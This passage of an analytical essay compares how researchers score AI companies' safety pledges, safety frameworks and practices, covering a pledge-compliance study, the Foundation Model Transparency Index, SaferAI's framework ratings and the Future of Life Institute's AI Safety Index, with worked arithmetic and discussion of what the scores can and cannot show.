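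This is a good argument that companies should publish more, but a weaker one that those that publish nothing are breaking their promises. Some of the zeros are clearly ambiguous. OpenAI got a zero for insider threat detection, but beside that score the preprint's appendix cites an article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". A job advertisement does not prove that OpenAI had a working programme, but it is a sign that the company was at least building one. The study excluded press reports, so it could not count this evidence.

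Meta's zeros for weight security are ambiguous for another reason. The researchers scored Meta on Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download. The pledge covered only proprietary, unreleased weights, so it required Meta to protect Llama 3.3's weights only until their release. Meta had also said it intended to set up insider threat detection, but had not shown that it had done so. It received the same score as Stability AI, for which the researchers found no relevant evidence.

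Asking the companies directly can reduce this uncertainty, as the Future of Life Institute does in its survey. In 2024, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* also wrote to the first seven signatories of the White House commitments, and six replied. She found more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking than of information sharing or public reporting. According to Wang and colleagues, her findings largely agreed with theirs, but her account relied on brief answers from the companies.

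### How much silence should change one's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, shows why a zero means more for some practices than for others. In this case it gives the chance that a company complies, given that it has published no proof:

P(complies | silent) = P(silent | complies) × P(complies) ÷ P(silent)

The result depends on how likely it seemed beforehand that the company complied, how often compliant companies publish proof, and how often noncompliant companies publish something that looks like proof. Nobody has measured these rates, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

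In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, 100 comply with a commitment and 100 do not, so the chance that a given company complies starts at 50%. Two of the noncompliant companies publish misleading evidence, and the other 98 are silent. If the commitment is to watermarking, and 90 of the complying companies publish proof, the other ten are silent. Only ten of the 108 silent companies then comply, so a company's silence should lower the estimate from 50% to about 9%.

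For weight security, suppose only 20 of the 100 complying companies publish proof, because the other 80 worry about helping attackers. Those 80 are then silent, along with the same 98 companies that do not comply, so about 45% of the 178 silent companies comply. An observer who started at 50% has learned almost nothing from the silence, but a yes-or-no study gives a silent company the same zero in both cases.

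The starting estimate of how likely the company is to comply also matters. The next table varies only that estimate and keeps the publication rates the same.

| Chance of compliance before looking | After silence on watermarking | After silence on weight security |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 17% |
| 50% | 9% | 45% |
| 80% | 29% | 77% |

Readers who find nothing about a company's weight security can reasonably keep whatever trust or scepticism they already had. This makes it harder for a scorecard to settle disagreements between those who trust the company and those who don't.

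The industry average is just as hard to interpret. Companies showed proof on about 17% of the weight security indicators. If complying companies publish proof 20% of the time, as in the example, about 81% of companies comply, but if they publish it 90% of the time, only about 17% do. The study's most widely quoted finding on security is therefore consistent with either most companies keeping this promise or very few doing so. It is good evidence that companies disclose little about how they protect weights, but not of how well they protect them.

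Wang and colleagues' point that some companies already publish such details matters here, because silence will become more suspicious as disclosing something about security becomes more normal. If 60% of complying companies published proof, silence would lower the estimated chance that a company complies from 50% to 29%. A tracker's search could therefore be more informative in a few years, even with the same method.

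The three zeros for weight security should also not count as three separate pieces of evidence. A company that has decided not to discuss its security will be silent on secure storage, insiders and access, so that one decision lowers its score by three points, or 10 percentage points of its total.

### Where silence is strong evidence

If a practice consists of publishing something, a company's silence shows that it didn't follow the practice. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia all reported safety tests of their flagship models but no results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, so each got a zero for reporting safety evaluations. The commitment was to report, so the zeros are correct even though the companies may have tested for these risks internally.

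Silence is nearly as strong a sign of inaction when a practice depends on outsiders knowing about it. A company that pays people to report weaknesses in its models has good reason to advertise the offer, so the eight companies that scored zero on this commitment probably had little in place. Private schemes are an exception. Cohere mentioned an invitation-only bounty programme but did not get the point because the researchers could not tell what the programme did. Promises to pause also depend on outsiders knowing about them, since a secret promise does little to hold a company to it.

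Watermarking is similar, because a company that labels its images wants users to recognise the labels. Apple said it intended to label AI-generated images but gave no evidence that it had, so its score of zero is fairly convincing.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to judge. A company gains from publishing reassuring results, so silence should raise some concern, but the company may be withholding details that would help someone build a weapon. Silence is most informative when it is selective. If a company publishes a long account of its testing that leaves out one danger on the agreed list, it probably did not test for that danger or did not like the result. Google's missing tests of tool use are therefore more informative than another company's publishing nothing about red-teaming.

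A company's silence about weight security, insider threats or confidential dealings with governments is weak evidence that it does nothing in those areas. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because of agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The source cited for both is an announcement by NIST, the US standards agency that housed the institute. Another company might have shared as much under an arrangement that neither it nor the government announced.

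A company's silence about incidents is also hard to interpret, because the company may have had none to report. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the nonprofit Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 documents to see how well 13 developers disclosed the effects of their models after release, including incidents. In such a review, a developer that had no incidents could leave the same public record as one that hid them.

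### Claims that outsiders cannot check

A yes-or-no study can also give a point for something that is not true. Wang and colleagues required publicly verifiable evidence, but for many indicators the public can verify only that the company made the statement. OpenAI got its point for limiting access to weights because it described AccessManager, an internal service that manages authorisation. Outsiders can't find out how many employees the service lets through.

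Some points also depended on small differences in wording. Anthropic got a point for security controls it was "implementing", according to the appendix, while Meta got none for an insider programme it intended to implement. The distinction is reasonable, but neither statement shows that a control was working.

In the example with 200 companies, publishing convincing evidence raises the probability that a company complies from 50% to 98% for watermarking and 91% for weight security. These figures are based on only 2% of noncompliant companies publishing such evidence. If 10% did, the probabilities would fall to 90% and 67%. The drop is larger for weight security because so few compliant companies publish evidence of it, so misleading claims make up a larger share of what is published.

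Companies are also more likely to make misleading claims about security than about watermarking, because outsiders cannot test how a company stores its weights. With watermarking, users and researchers can test the company's images, and a false claim would soon embarrass it. Readers can therefore learn little from a company's silence about security and not much more from a public claim, so only reviewers with inside access could give a firm answer.

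Eight companies had published accounts of how they were meeting the commitments, and Wang and colleagues rejected some of their claims. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by releasing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce took credit for a bug bounty programme without specifying that it covered AI systems. In both cases, the researchers could see that the claim did not match the pledge even if it was true, but they had no comparable way to catch a false claim that did match.

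They also gave a company credit for a good step even when its other actions undermined that step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A tracker that applied the same rule to extreme risks could credit a company for publishing research on safeguards even if it released a model without them.

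### A high score for disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has no such ambiguity about silence, because it aims to measure only what companies disclose. A company that publishes nothing about its training data should score zero on that topic. Readers go wrong when they treat a high score as a sign that a company's models are safe.

The project site for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives results for 13 companies in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, more than double the average and the highest score in any of the three editions. The indicators cover the data and computing power used to build a model, the model's properties, and how people use it after release. A company can earn many of the points by documenting its data sources or the size of its model, but such documentation doesn't make a dangerous model safer.

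In the White House study, IBM scored zero for red-teaming, weight security, and rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses. IBM had volunteers and an outside company attack its models, but the researchers found too little detail about either exercise to give it any points. The two studies looked at different versions of IBM's Granite model, and the White House study also scores disclosure, so its zeros do not prove that IBM's safeguards were weak. They show that a company can be exceptionally open about how it built a model and still leave the public with little evidence on the practices that matter most for extreme risks. IBM is also not one of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index of frontier developers, so it may have less need of such safeguards than the companies it outscored.

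OpenAI had the opposite result, coming first in the White House study but in the bottom two of the six companies that the transparency index has scored in all three editions. It got no points for basic information about its model, such as size and architecture. Withholding those facts may hurt accountability and research, but it has little bearing on whether OpenAI tests its models' ability to help with biological weapons.

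A company's score also depends on how far it cooperates. The researchers ask each company to submit a report on itself, and Stanford CRFM says that the share agreeing to do so fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Seven of the 13 companies submitted reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), and the researchers wrote the other six from public material, using an AI agent to help find anything they had missed. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by fewer than ten, so a company that stops cooperating can still score well if it has already published enough. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary of the results, concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on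 industry-wide incentives. A fall like Mistral's is therefore a reason to ask what the company has stopped publishing, but not evidence that its safeguards got weaker.

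## Scoring the text of safety frameworks

A company's silence about a practice is less of a problem for trackers that score safety frameworks, because they assess only what the text commits the company to. A framework that doesn't mention internal audit doesn't commit the company to it, even if the company does audits privately. The difficulty is deciding how much credit to give each sentence, and the first attempts used very simple methods.

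In 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies that six companies had published at the UK government's request with the 42 practices on the government's list. A policy got 2 points for each practice it met, 1 if it perhaps met it, and 0 if it did not, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked each score. Anthropic got 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

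Anthropic was the only one of the six companies that had already published a policy on responsible capability scaling. It lost most of its points on the government's questions about training data, most of which it left unanswered, apparently because it read them as questions about its users' data. All six companies met the recommendation to "conduct research to advance AI safety", which the researchers thought might mean the recommendation was too vague. None met the recommendation to let outsiders examine training data.

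METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records which of nine elements appear in each of twelve frameworks. All twelve include safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover model weight security, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Seven include plans to bring out a model's full abilities during tests.

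METR meant this as a description, and it would make a poor ranking. Six frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates. SaferAI's scores for these six range from 18% to 34%. METR also counts xAI among the companies that cover weight security. But xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", and Stelling and colleagues gave it zero for its security measures.

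Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a finer-grained method in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which grades frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, but they did not apply it to any company. Stelling and colleagues thought that criteria such as "robustness" did not specify which practices would earn a good grade, so they wrote much narrower ones.

### From a sentence to a percentage

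SaferAI scored the twelve companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit. Six other signatories, including Mistral, had promised a framework but had not published one. They received no score, so Cohere ranks last even though it did more than they did.

The researchers wrote 65 criteria based on the scheme by Campos and colleagues. They grouped the criteria into four dimensions that match the parts of that scheme: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total score.

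Every criterion has a checklist. The checklist for whether a company has stated its risk tolerance requires a clear tolerance for each kind of risk. This could be an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks, a number of deaths for biological weapons, or just a described scenario.

The possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. The steps are smaller at the bottom because the researchers thought that distinguishing a bare mention from no mention required more precision than distinguishing between two middling treatments.

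On risk tolerance, Meta got 75% for listing the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from fraud. xAI got 50% for setting a limit for misuse, of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind got 10% for referring to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

Two further criteria cover whether a company includes probabilities in its risk tolerance, and no company scored above 10% on either. OpenAI, for example, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't say how likely such harm would have to be before it considered the risk too high.

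A company also scores lower for saying it "may consider" an action than for saying it "will" take it. The researchers reason that a framework should settle, before a danger appears, what the company will do, so that its staff, regulators and the public can examine the plan. They accept that outside audits can provide accountability without firm promises, and some criteria give credit for such audits.

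One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency between companies, and the team went back over them until few disagreements remained. The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for every score, so readers can easily challenge any of them. The White House study tested reliability better by having two people score everything separately, because a reviewer who starts from a colleague's score will probably end up close to it.

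### The arithmetic

A company's total is a weighted sum of its scores on the criteria:

company score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₆₅s₆₅

Here s is the score on a criterion, w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. In a few places, a high score for outside verification can replace the average of the criteria beside it.

The weights are nested. Stating a tolerance in words counts for 33% of defining the tolerance, which counts for 80% of setting one, which counts for 35% of risk analysis and evaluation, which counts for 25% of the total. The criterion is therefore worth about 2.3% of the total (0.33 × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25), so Meta's 75% on it adds 1.7 percentage points to its overall score.

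Since the four dimensions count equally, the total is their average. Anthropic's scores of 26, 21, 41 and 49 average 34.25, which matches its published 34%, and the other eleven totals match to within rounding. The published scores for measures against loss of control can be reproduced only if one criterion has a weight of 33%, not the 40% stated in the table. Correcting this error would not change any company's total by as much as 0.1 percentage points.

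The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the total for an imaginary company that matched the best score any of the twelve got on each criterion:

peer ceiling = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₆₅m₆₅

Here m is the highest score any company got on a criterion. Decision-making has four equally weighted criteria. Microsoft did best on naming who is responsible for each risk (75%), G42 on having a risk committee of managers (90%), and NVIDIA on handling incidents (75%). Six companies shared the top score on rules for approving a model (75%). These four top scores average 79%, while G42, the best single company on decision-making, got 54%. The ceilings for the four dimensions are 47%, 39%, 54% and 75%, which average 54%.

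### What the twelve frameworks scored

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
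| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

No company reached 50% in any dimension, and eight of the twelve got 20% or less overall.

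Small differences in this table mean little. An average criterion carries one sixty-fifth of the total, so raising one score from 25% to 50% adds about 0.4 points. Three such changes would erase Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, and two would bring Google DeepMind level with Meta. Reasonable scorers could easily disagree that much, and the researchers accept that the line between "partially" and "moderately" addressed isn't always sharp. Anthropic's lead over Microsoft is much more reliable, since erasing it would take about forty such changes.

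The panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also put Meta and Google DeepMind in a different order, giving Google DeepMind's safety framework a C and Meta's a C−.

Nine companies scored zero for finding risks that nobody has thought of yet, and the other three scored 10% or less. Amazon and G42 suggested that attacking their own models might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process for finding them. Meta did better on watching for new risks after release, with plans for regular workshops on how its models might do harm. Looking for new risks matters because a company whose framework is built around biological weapons and hacking has no reason to notice other extreme risks.

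Meta's 22% was the highest score for setting a risk tolerance, which combines criteria on wording, probabilities and process. SaferAI's scale partly explains the low scores, because a company that described its tolerance perfectly in words but gave no probabilities would get only about 26%, plus up to 20% for consulting outsiders and for explaining departures from the norms of other industries. But even Meta fell short of 26%, and almost every company got zero on consulting outsiders.

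Within risk treatment, companies scored lowest on measures against loss of control, with a median of 6%. OpenAI got the highest score, 30%, for listing properties that would make a misaligned model safe enough, such as being unable to carry out tasks on its own, but it gave no measurable test for them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind described research they intended to do. That may be all a company can honestly offer in an open research area, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the company would be ready in time.

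The frameworks also lack numerical limits for safeguards against misuse. No company came close to setting one that an outside tester could check, such as "fewer than 1% of attempts to get round the safeguards may succeed".

On independent oversight, only Anthropic scored well for having an executive risk officer. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to train or release models, though the framework does not make clear whether the officer's role is to make these decisions or to challenge them. Seven companies got zero on internal audit. OpenAI and Naver each got 90% for board oversight, and OpenAI's board can reverse management's decisions. Anthropic promised an outside review roughly once a year, but only of whether it followed its procedures, not of how well they worked. All twelve companies got zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

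Cohere's framework, which scored 8%, covers dangers such as malware and illegal discrimination. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Cohere and NVIDIA concentrate on risks in particular areas of use, whereas most of the other frameworks focus on catastrophes. Cohere said it left out radiological and nuclear risks and models that copy themselves because research on how likely these risks are is still immature. SaferAI gave this explanation 10%. A reader who agreed with Cohere would find the 8% total too harsh, but it seems fair as a measure of Cohere's plans against extreme risks.

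### What a promise on paper is worth

These scores are based on what companies promise rather than what they do, so a careful company that writes little could score below a careless one that writes well. Stelling and colleagues accept this, and say that outsiders cannot tell the two apart without independent audits. But they chose practices that they think companies ought to document publicly, so they argue that a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. Detailed promises may expose a company to legal liability, but they see this as the accountability a framework should provide.

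This reply justifies the low scores as criticism of the documents, but it doesn't help much in finding out what the companies do. Amazon, for example, got zero on internal audit, though a company of its size almost certainly has internal auditors. Readers can't tell from its framework whether those auditors look at the risks of its AI models. The researchers suggest comparing written commitments with documented practice, and until somebody does, a higher score is at best weak evidence of safer conduct.

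A second weakness is that companies earn points for having a limit or a process, regardless of its quality. OpenAI and xAI both got 50% for stating a tolerance in words, although xAI's figure of one hundred deaths is far stricter than OpenAI's "thousands of people". A company could also set its capability thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model, or hire an auditor who lacked the expertise, without losing points. Stelling and colleagues concede this and say that judging quality would require internal documents and data on how well safeguards perform. The study can therefore show that a framework is too vague to be adequate, but not that a detailed one is good enough.

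The penalty for discretionary wording is easier to defend, because "may" makes it nearly impossible to show later that a company broke a commitment. But SaferAI applied the penalty unevenly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI tied for the best score, 50%, on promises to stop development when safeguards fall short. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" at its critical threshold. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable", which leaves the decision almost entirely to xAI. SaferAI itself calls this wording heavily hedged. It may have rounded xAI's score up, since the scale has no score between 25% and 50%.

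Firm wording can also have drawbacks. Stelling and colleagues cite Holden Karnofsky's argument, made when Anthropic revised its framework in 2026, that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. A team that knows a bad test result will force an expensive halt has a reason to interpret the result generously. The researchers don't take a side. They say flexible wording may suit a framework meant to help a company learn, but is more worrying in one that outsiders are supposed to hold the company to. They found that current frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn.

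Some companies also keep their freedom by tying their standards to what competitors do. Anthropic wrote in its framework that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival built an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, though it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a competitor's dangerous release could make Meta's own model acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum has pointed out that fixed thresholds put a careful company at a disadvantage when others proceed. That is a real problem, but if every company adopts relative standards, they can all become less safe without breaking their frameworks.

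### Is the benchmark fair?

Aviation and nuclear power developed their practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents. Frontier AI companies have had frameworks only since 2023, and some of the methods they would need don't exist yet. On this view, one should expect a median score of 18% from a young field, and the score is weak evidence of how seriously companies take the risks.

Stelling and colleagues agree that the low scores may be natural. They chose this benchmark anyway because regulators and investors may expect AI companies to provide the same assurance as other dangerous industries. They add that waiting for accidents is a poor way to learn when one accident could be irreversible.

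The field's youth is a better excuse for low scores in risk analysis and evaluation than for low scores in governance. Nobody yet knows how to link a model's test results to a probability of catastrophe, and the peer ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation is only 39%. But banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board committees and internal auditors, and an AI company could adopt these without new science. The peer ceiling for governance is 75%, yet the median is only 20%. The researchers suggest that companies still need to develop methods for risk analysis, whereas in governance they have failed to adopt practices that already exist. This seems right to me judging from the documents, though some companies may have governance practices they haven't written down.

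The peer ceiling is limited evidence of feasibility because it shows only what some company was willing to put in writing for each practice. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five companies that the researchers regard as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). G42, for instance, scored highest on the use of outside auditors, with 90% for promising an annual external audit. The researchers note that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they promise, which makes ambitious promises easier to make.

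Taking the highest of twelve scores also tends to select scores that were too generous, so scoring errors raise the ceiling more than they lower it. One company might also struggle to adopt everything at once. Part of the ceiling comes from Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that Anthropic consults on changes to its policy, and most companies have nothing similar. A total well above 18% is surely possible, but 54% shouldn't be treated as a target that any company could reach by copying text.

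SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, a conflict of interest that the researchers disclose. G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. A company that takes advice from the people who wrote the criteria will probably do well on them, even if the scoring is honest. G42's advantage is mostly in governance, where it scored 38%, and it is close to the median in the other three dimensions.

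The conflict has little effect on the overall findings. Without G42, the median would still be 18% and the peer ceiling would fall by about 1.5 points, to roughly 52%, mainly because no other company scored near G42's 90% for a risk committee of managers. Readers who distrust G42's score can check the published reasoning behind it.

### Scores and revised frameworks

SaferAI says it will keep its method fixed so that scores can be compared over time. But its first ratings, from October 2024, also counted system cards and research papers, so a difference between a company's 2024 score and its score in the study could come from the change of method.

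Companies also revise their frameworks faster than researchers can publish. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised theirs while the study was under way, and SaferAI lowered several of their scores because the new versions were vaguer. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, so the table above, which covers the 2025 frameworks, does not show where each company stands now.

A company can remove a promise from its framework with little effect on its total score. Anthropic's February 2026 revision removed its promise to pause unilaterally. The criterion on halting development carries 3.25% of the total, and Anthropic had scored 50% on it. If that score fell to zero and nothing else changed, Anthropic's total would drop by only 1.6 points, from 34% to about 33%. To find out whether a framework still contains a particular promise, readers have to look at the score for the relevant criterion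 or at the text itself.

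## Grading by an expert panel

SaferAI's criteria can show that a framework provides for an auditor, but not whether the auditor would be competent. Someone who knows the field has to judge that. For the AI Safety Index, seven outside experts give each company letter grades after reading a file of evidence on it. They can give credit for a test's quality, not just its existence. But other people can't retrace an expert's judgment the way they can retrace a checklist.

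The Future of Life Institute has published four editions since November 2024. In the latest, from July 2026, no company got an overall grade above C+.

### From evidence to letters

The July 2026 edition covers the eight companies from the previous edition plus Mistral. The institute kept 35 earlier indicators and added two, on major safety incidents and on military use of AI. The 37 indicators fall into six domains:

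- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, and rewards for reporting weaknesses
- Current Harms (9): safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, incidents and military use
- Safety Frameworks (4): the four dimensions of SaferAI's scheme
- Existential Safety (4): plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- Governance & Accountability (4): company structure and whistleblower protection
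- Information Sharing (10): published model specifications, pledges signed, incident reporting and positions on regulation

The institute's staff prepare a sheet for each indicator with its definition, why it matters, any relevant laws, and what they found on each company. Much of the evidence concerns one flagship model per company, such as Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The evidence cut-off was 3 June 2026, and the reviewers received the sheets that day. The institute publishes all of the sheets.

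The company survey has 35 questions, including 16 about whistleblowing, six about outside testing and three about internal use of models. This time the institute also asked companies about their financial, governance and commercial ties to outside testers. Five of the nine companies answered the survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported the same number for the winter edition.

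Some of the answers were unflattering. OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, and Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside tests before release. Companies that didn't reply avoided such admissions but lost credit on the Information Sharing indicator for answering the survey.

The reviewers were Sneha Revanur, who leads Encode, a youth organisation that advocates AI regulation, and six academics, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger. Each reviewer graded only the domains closest to their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain.

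A short scale describes what each grade means. In Risk Assessment, an A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art tests with independent review. A C means partial assessments with little external input, and an F means no credible assessment. The institute calls these standards absolute, so every company could in principle get an A. But the state of the art changes, so a company that kept running the same tests could see its grade fall.

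### The arithmetic

Each letter has a value on the American grade scale: 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A−, and so on down to 0.7 for a D− and 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domains:

overall score = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅ + d₆) ÷ 6

Here d is a company's average grade in one domain. Anthropic's six printed letter grades are C+, B−, B−, D+, B and B+, which average (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55. The published score is 2.66.

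The gap comes from rounding. The institute prints a letter for each domain but calculates the overall score from the averages behind the letters, and it seems to round the letters down. Each company's overall score, for all nine published, is higher than the average of its printed letters. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 is almost exactly a C+, and the text of the institute's report calls it a C+, but the table shows a C.

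Rounding down greatly affects the headline results. The institute emphasises that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. If it rounded to the nearest letter, only Mistral (0.33) would fail, xAI (0.65) and DeepSeek (0.47) would get a D−, and Anthropic's C+ would become a B−. The numerical scores are therefore a better guide than the letters.

Because the six domains count equally, the four indicators in Existential Safety together carry as much weight as the ten in Information Sharing. If reviewers weighted indicators equally within each domain, each Existential Safety indicator would make up 4.2% of the total and each Information Sharing indicator 1.7%. Anthropic does best in the domain with the most indicators, so weighting all 37 indicators equally would raise the average of its printed letter grades from 2.55 to 2.68.

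### The grades

The table combines the July 2026 results with the overall scores that the Future of Life Institute published in December 2025.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ (2.67) |
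| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | C (2.28) | C+ (2.31) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | C (2.01) | C (2.08) |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) | D (1.10) |
| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | D− (0.88) | D (1.12) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | D− (0.87) | D− (0.98) |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) | D (1.17) |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | F (0.47) | D (1.02) |
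| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− | F (0.33) | Not included |

The top three companies all got a C+ in Risk Assessment, but the institute puts OpenAI first for the breadth of its tests and its range of outside testers. Five outside organisations, including US and UK government institutes, tested versions of GPT-5.5, but none had continuous access for more than about three weeks. None of the nine companies was found to have had independent experts check its own tests for dangerous capabilities.

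Five companies have published safety frameworks. Reviewers complained that the thresholds in them are seldom measurable, that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release. This domain is meant to evaluate published frameworks, so the D− that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got without having one is generous. Reviewers gave them that grade partly because they have safety teams.

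The lowest grades were in Existential Safety. Reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" for highly advanced AI, but rated them above the others for their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer criticised companies for relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". Detecting a dangerous tendency can help a company prevent harm if it then holds the model back, so the criticism is stronger against a company that has no plan for what to do after detecting one.

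A D+ in this domain is not clear evidence that a company has behaved badly. Nobody has shown how to control an AI system that surpasses its developers, so a company could try hard and still have no credible plan. The grade does show that the panel considers what these companies are doing now inadequate, whatever the reason. The studies of pledges and frameworks mostly could not assess adequacy.

For Governance, reviewers looked at whistleblowing policies, which only Anthropic and OpenAI had published. Google DeepMind and Meta gave some details in the survey or published related policies. Even the leading companies' policies scored at or near zero on how the company would investigate a report. Reviewers also looked at conduct, and marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

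Much of Current Harms, such as lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, has little to do with extreme risk, but it also includes a test of how models respond to hazardous expert-level questions about viruses. The scores are presumably the share of questions that a model answered, since lower is better in the institute's table. Opus 4.7 scored 42%, Grok 4.3 44% and GPT-5.5 84%, while the models from Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral all scored above 98%. The test is one of six behind a single indicator, so it would account for only 0.3% of a company's total if weights were equal at every level.

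None of the four benchmark indicators in this domain had results for Meta's flagship, Muse Spark. Meta's D− therefore depends on the other five, including its record on child safety.

### Human uplift trials, from evidence to grade

A human uplift trial measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous. One group uses the model and a comparison group works without it, for instance with only internet search. The institute looks for controlled trials with realistic tasks, relevant experts, published methods, and a version of the model without safety filters.

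These trials can reveal things that written tests miss. Google DeepMind acknowledges that it is unclear how well its tests reflect real-world risk, since laboratory work depends on practical skills that are hard to capture in text. A model might answer most questions about growing a virus correctly but be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory, or it might answer poorly and still be useful there.

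The evidence sheet has information on only three companies, and the entry for each of the other six is "Not Mentioned". Anthropic ran two trials on Opus 4.6, including one in which PhD-level experts had to work out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, but none on Opus 4.7. OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised trial since the GPT-5 system card. An outside laboratory, Panoplia, had run a randomised trial in which novices did physical laboratory work with the help of models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't mention a new one.

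Reviewers then had to decide how much weight to give an older trial. Opus 4.7 is the direct successor of Opus 4.6, so a lenient reviewer could treat the earlier results as nearly as good as new ones. A strict reviewer could reply that a trial is meant to find out what has changed. A trial also matters somewhat less if the company already assumes its model is dangerous. OpenAI, for example, treated GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which its framework requires stronger safeguards.

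In its summary, the institute takes the strict view and counts the lack of trials on flagship models as one of three omissions found at nearly all the companies. One reviewer called it "a big threat vector". Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, then reported that none of the nine companies runs such trials, without mentioning that the finding was limited to flagship models, which makes it sound worse than it is.

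The trials are one of six indicators in Risk Assessment, where all three companies got a C+. With equal weights, they would account for 2.8% of the overall score, but a reviewer could have given them half the domain's weight or none. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had given both Anthropic and OpenAI a B for Risk Assessment. The missing trials may have contributed to the drop, but the published material doesn't show how much.

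### Changes since 2024

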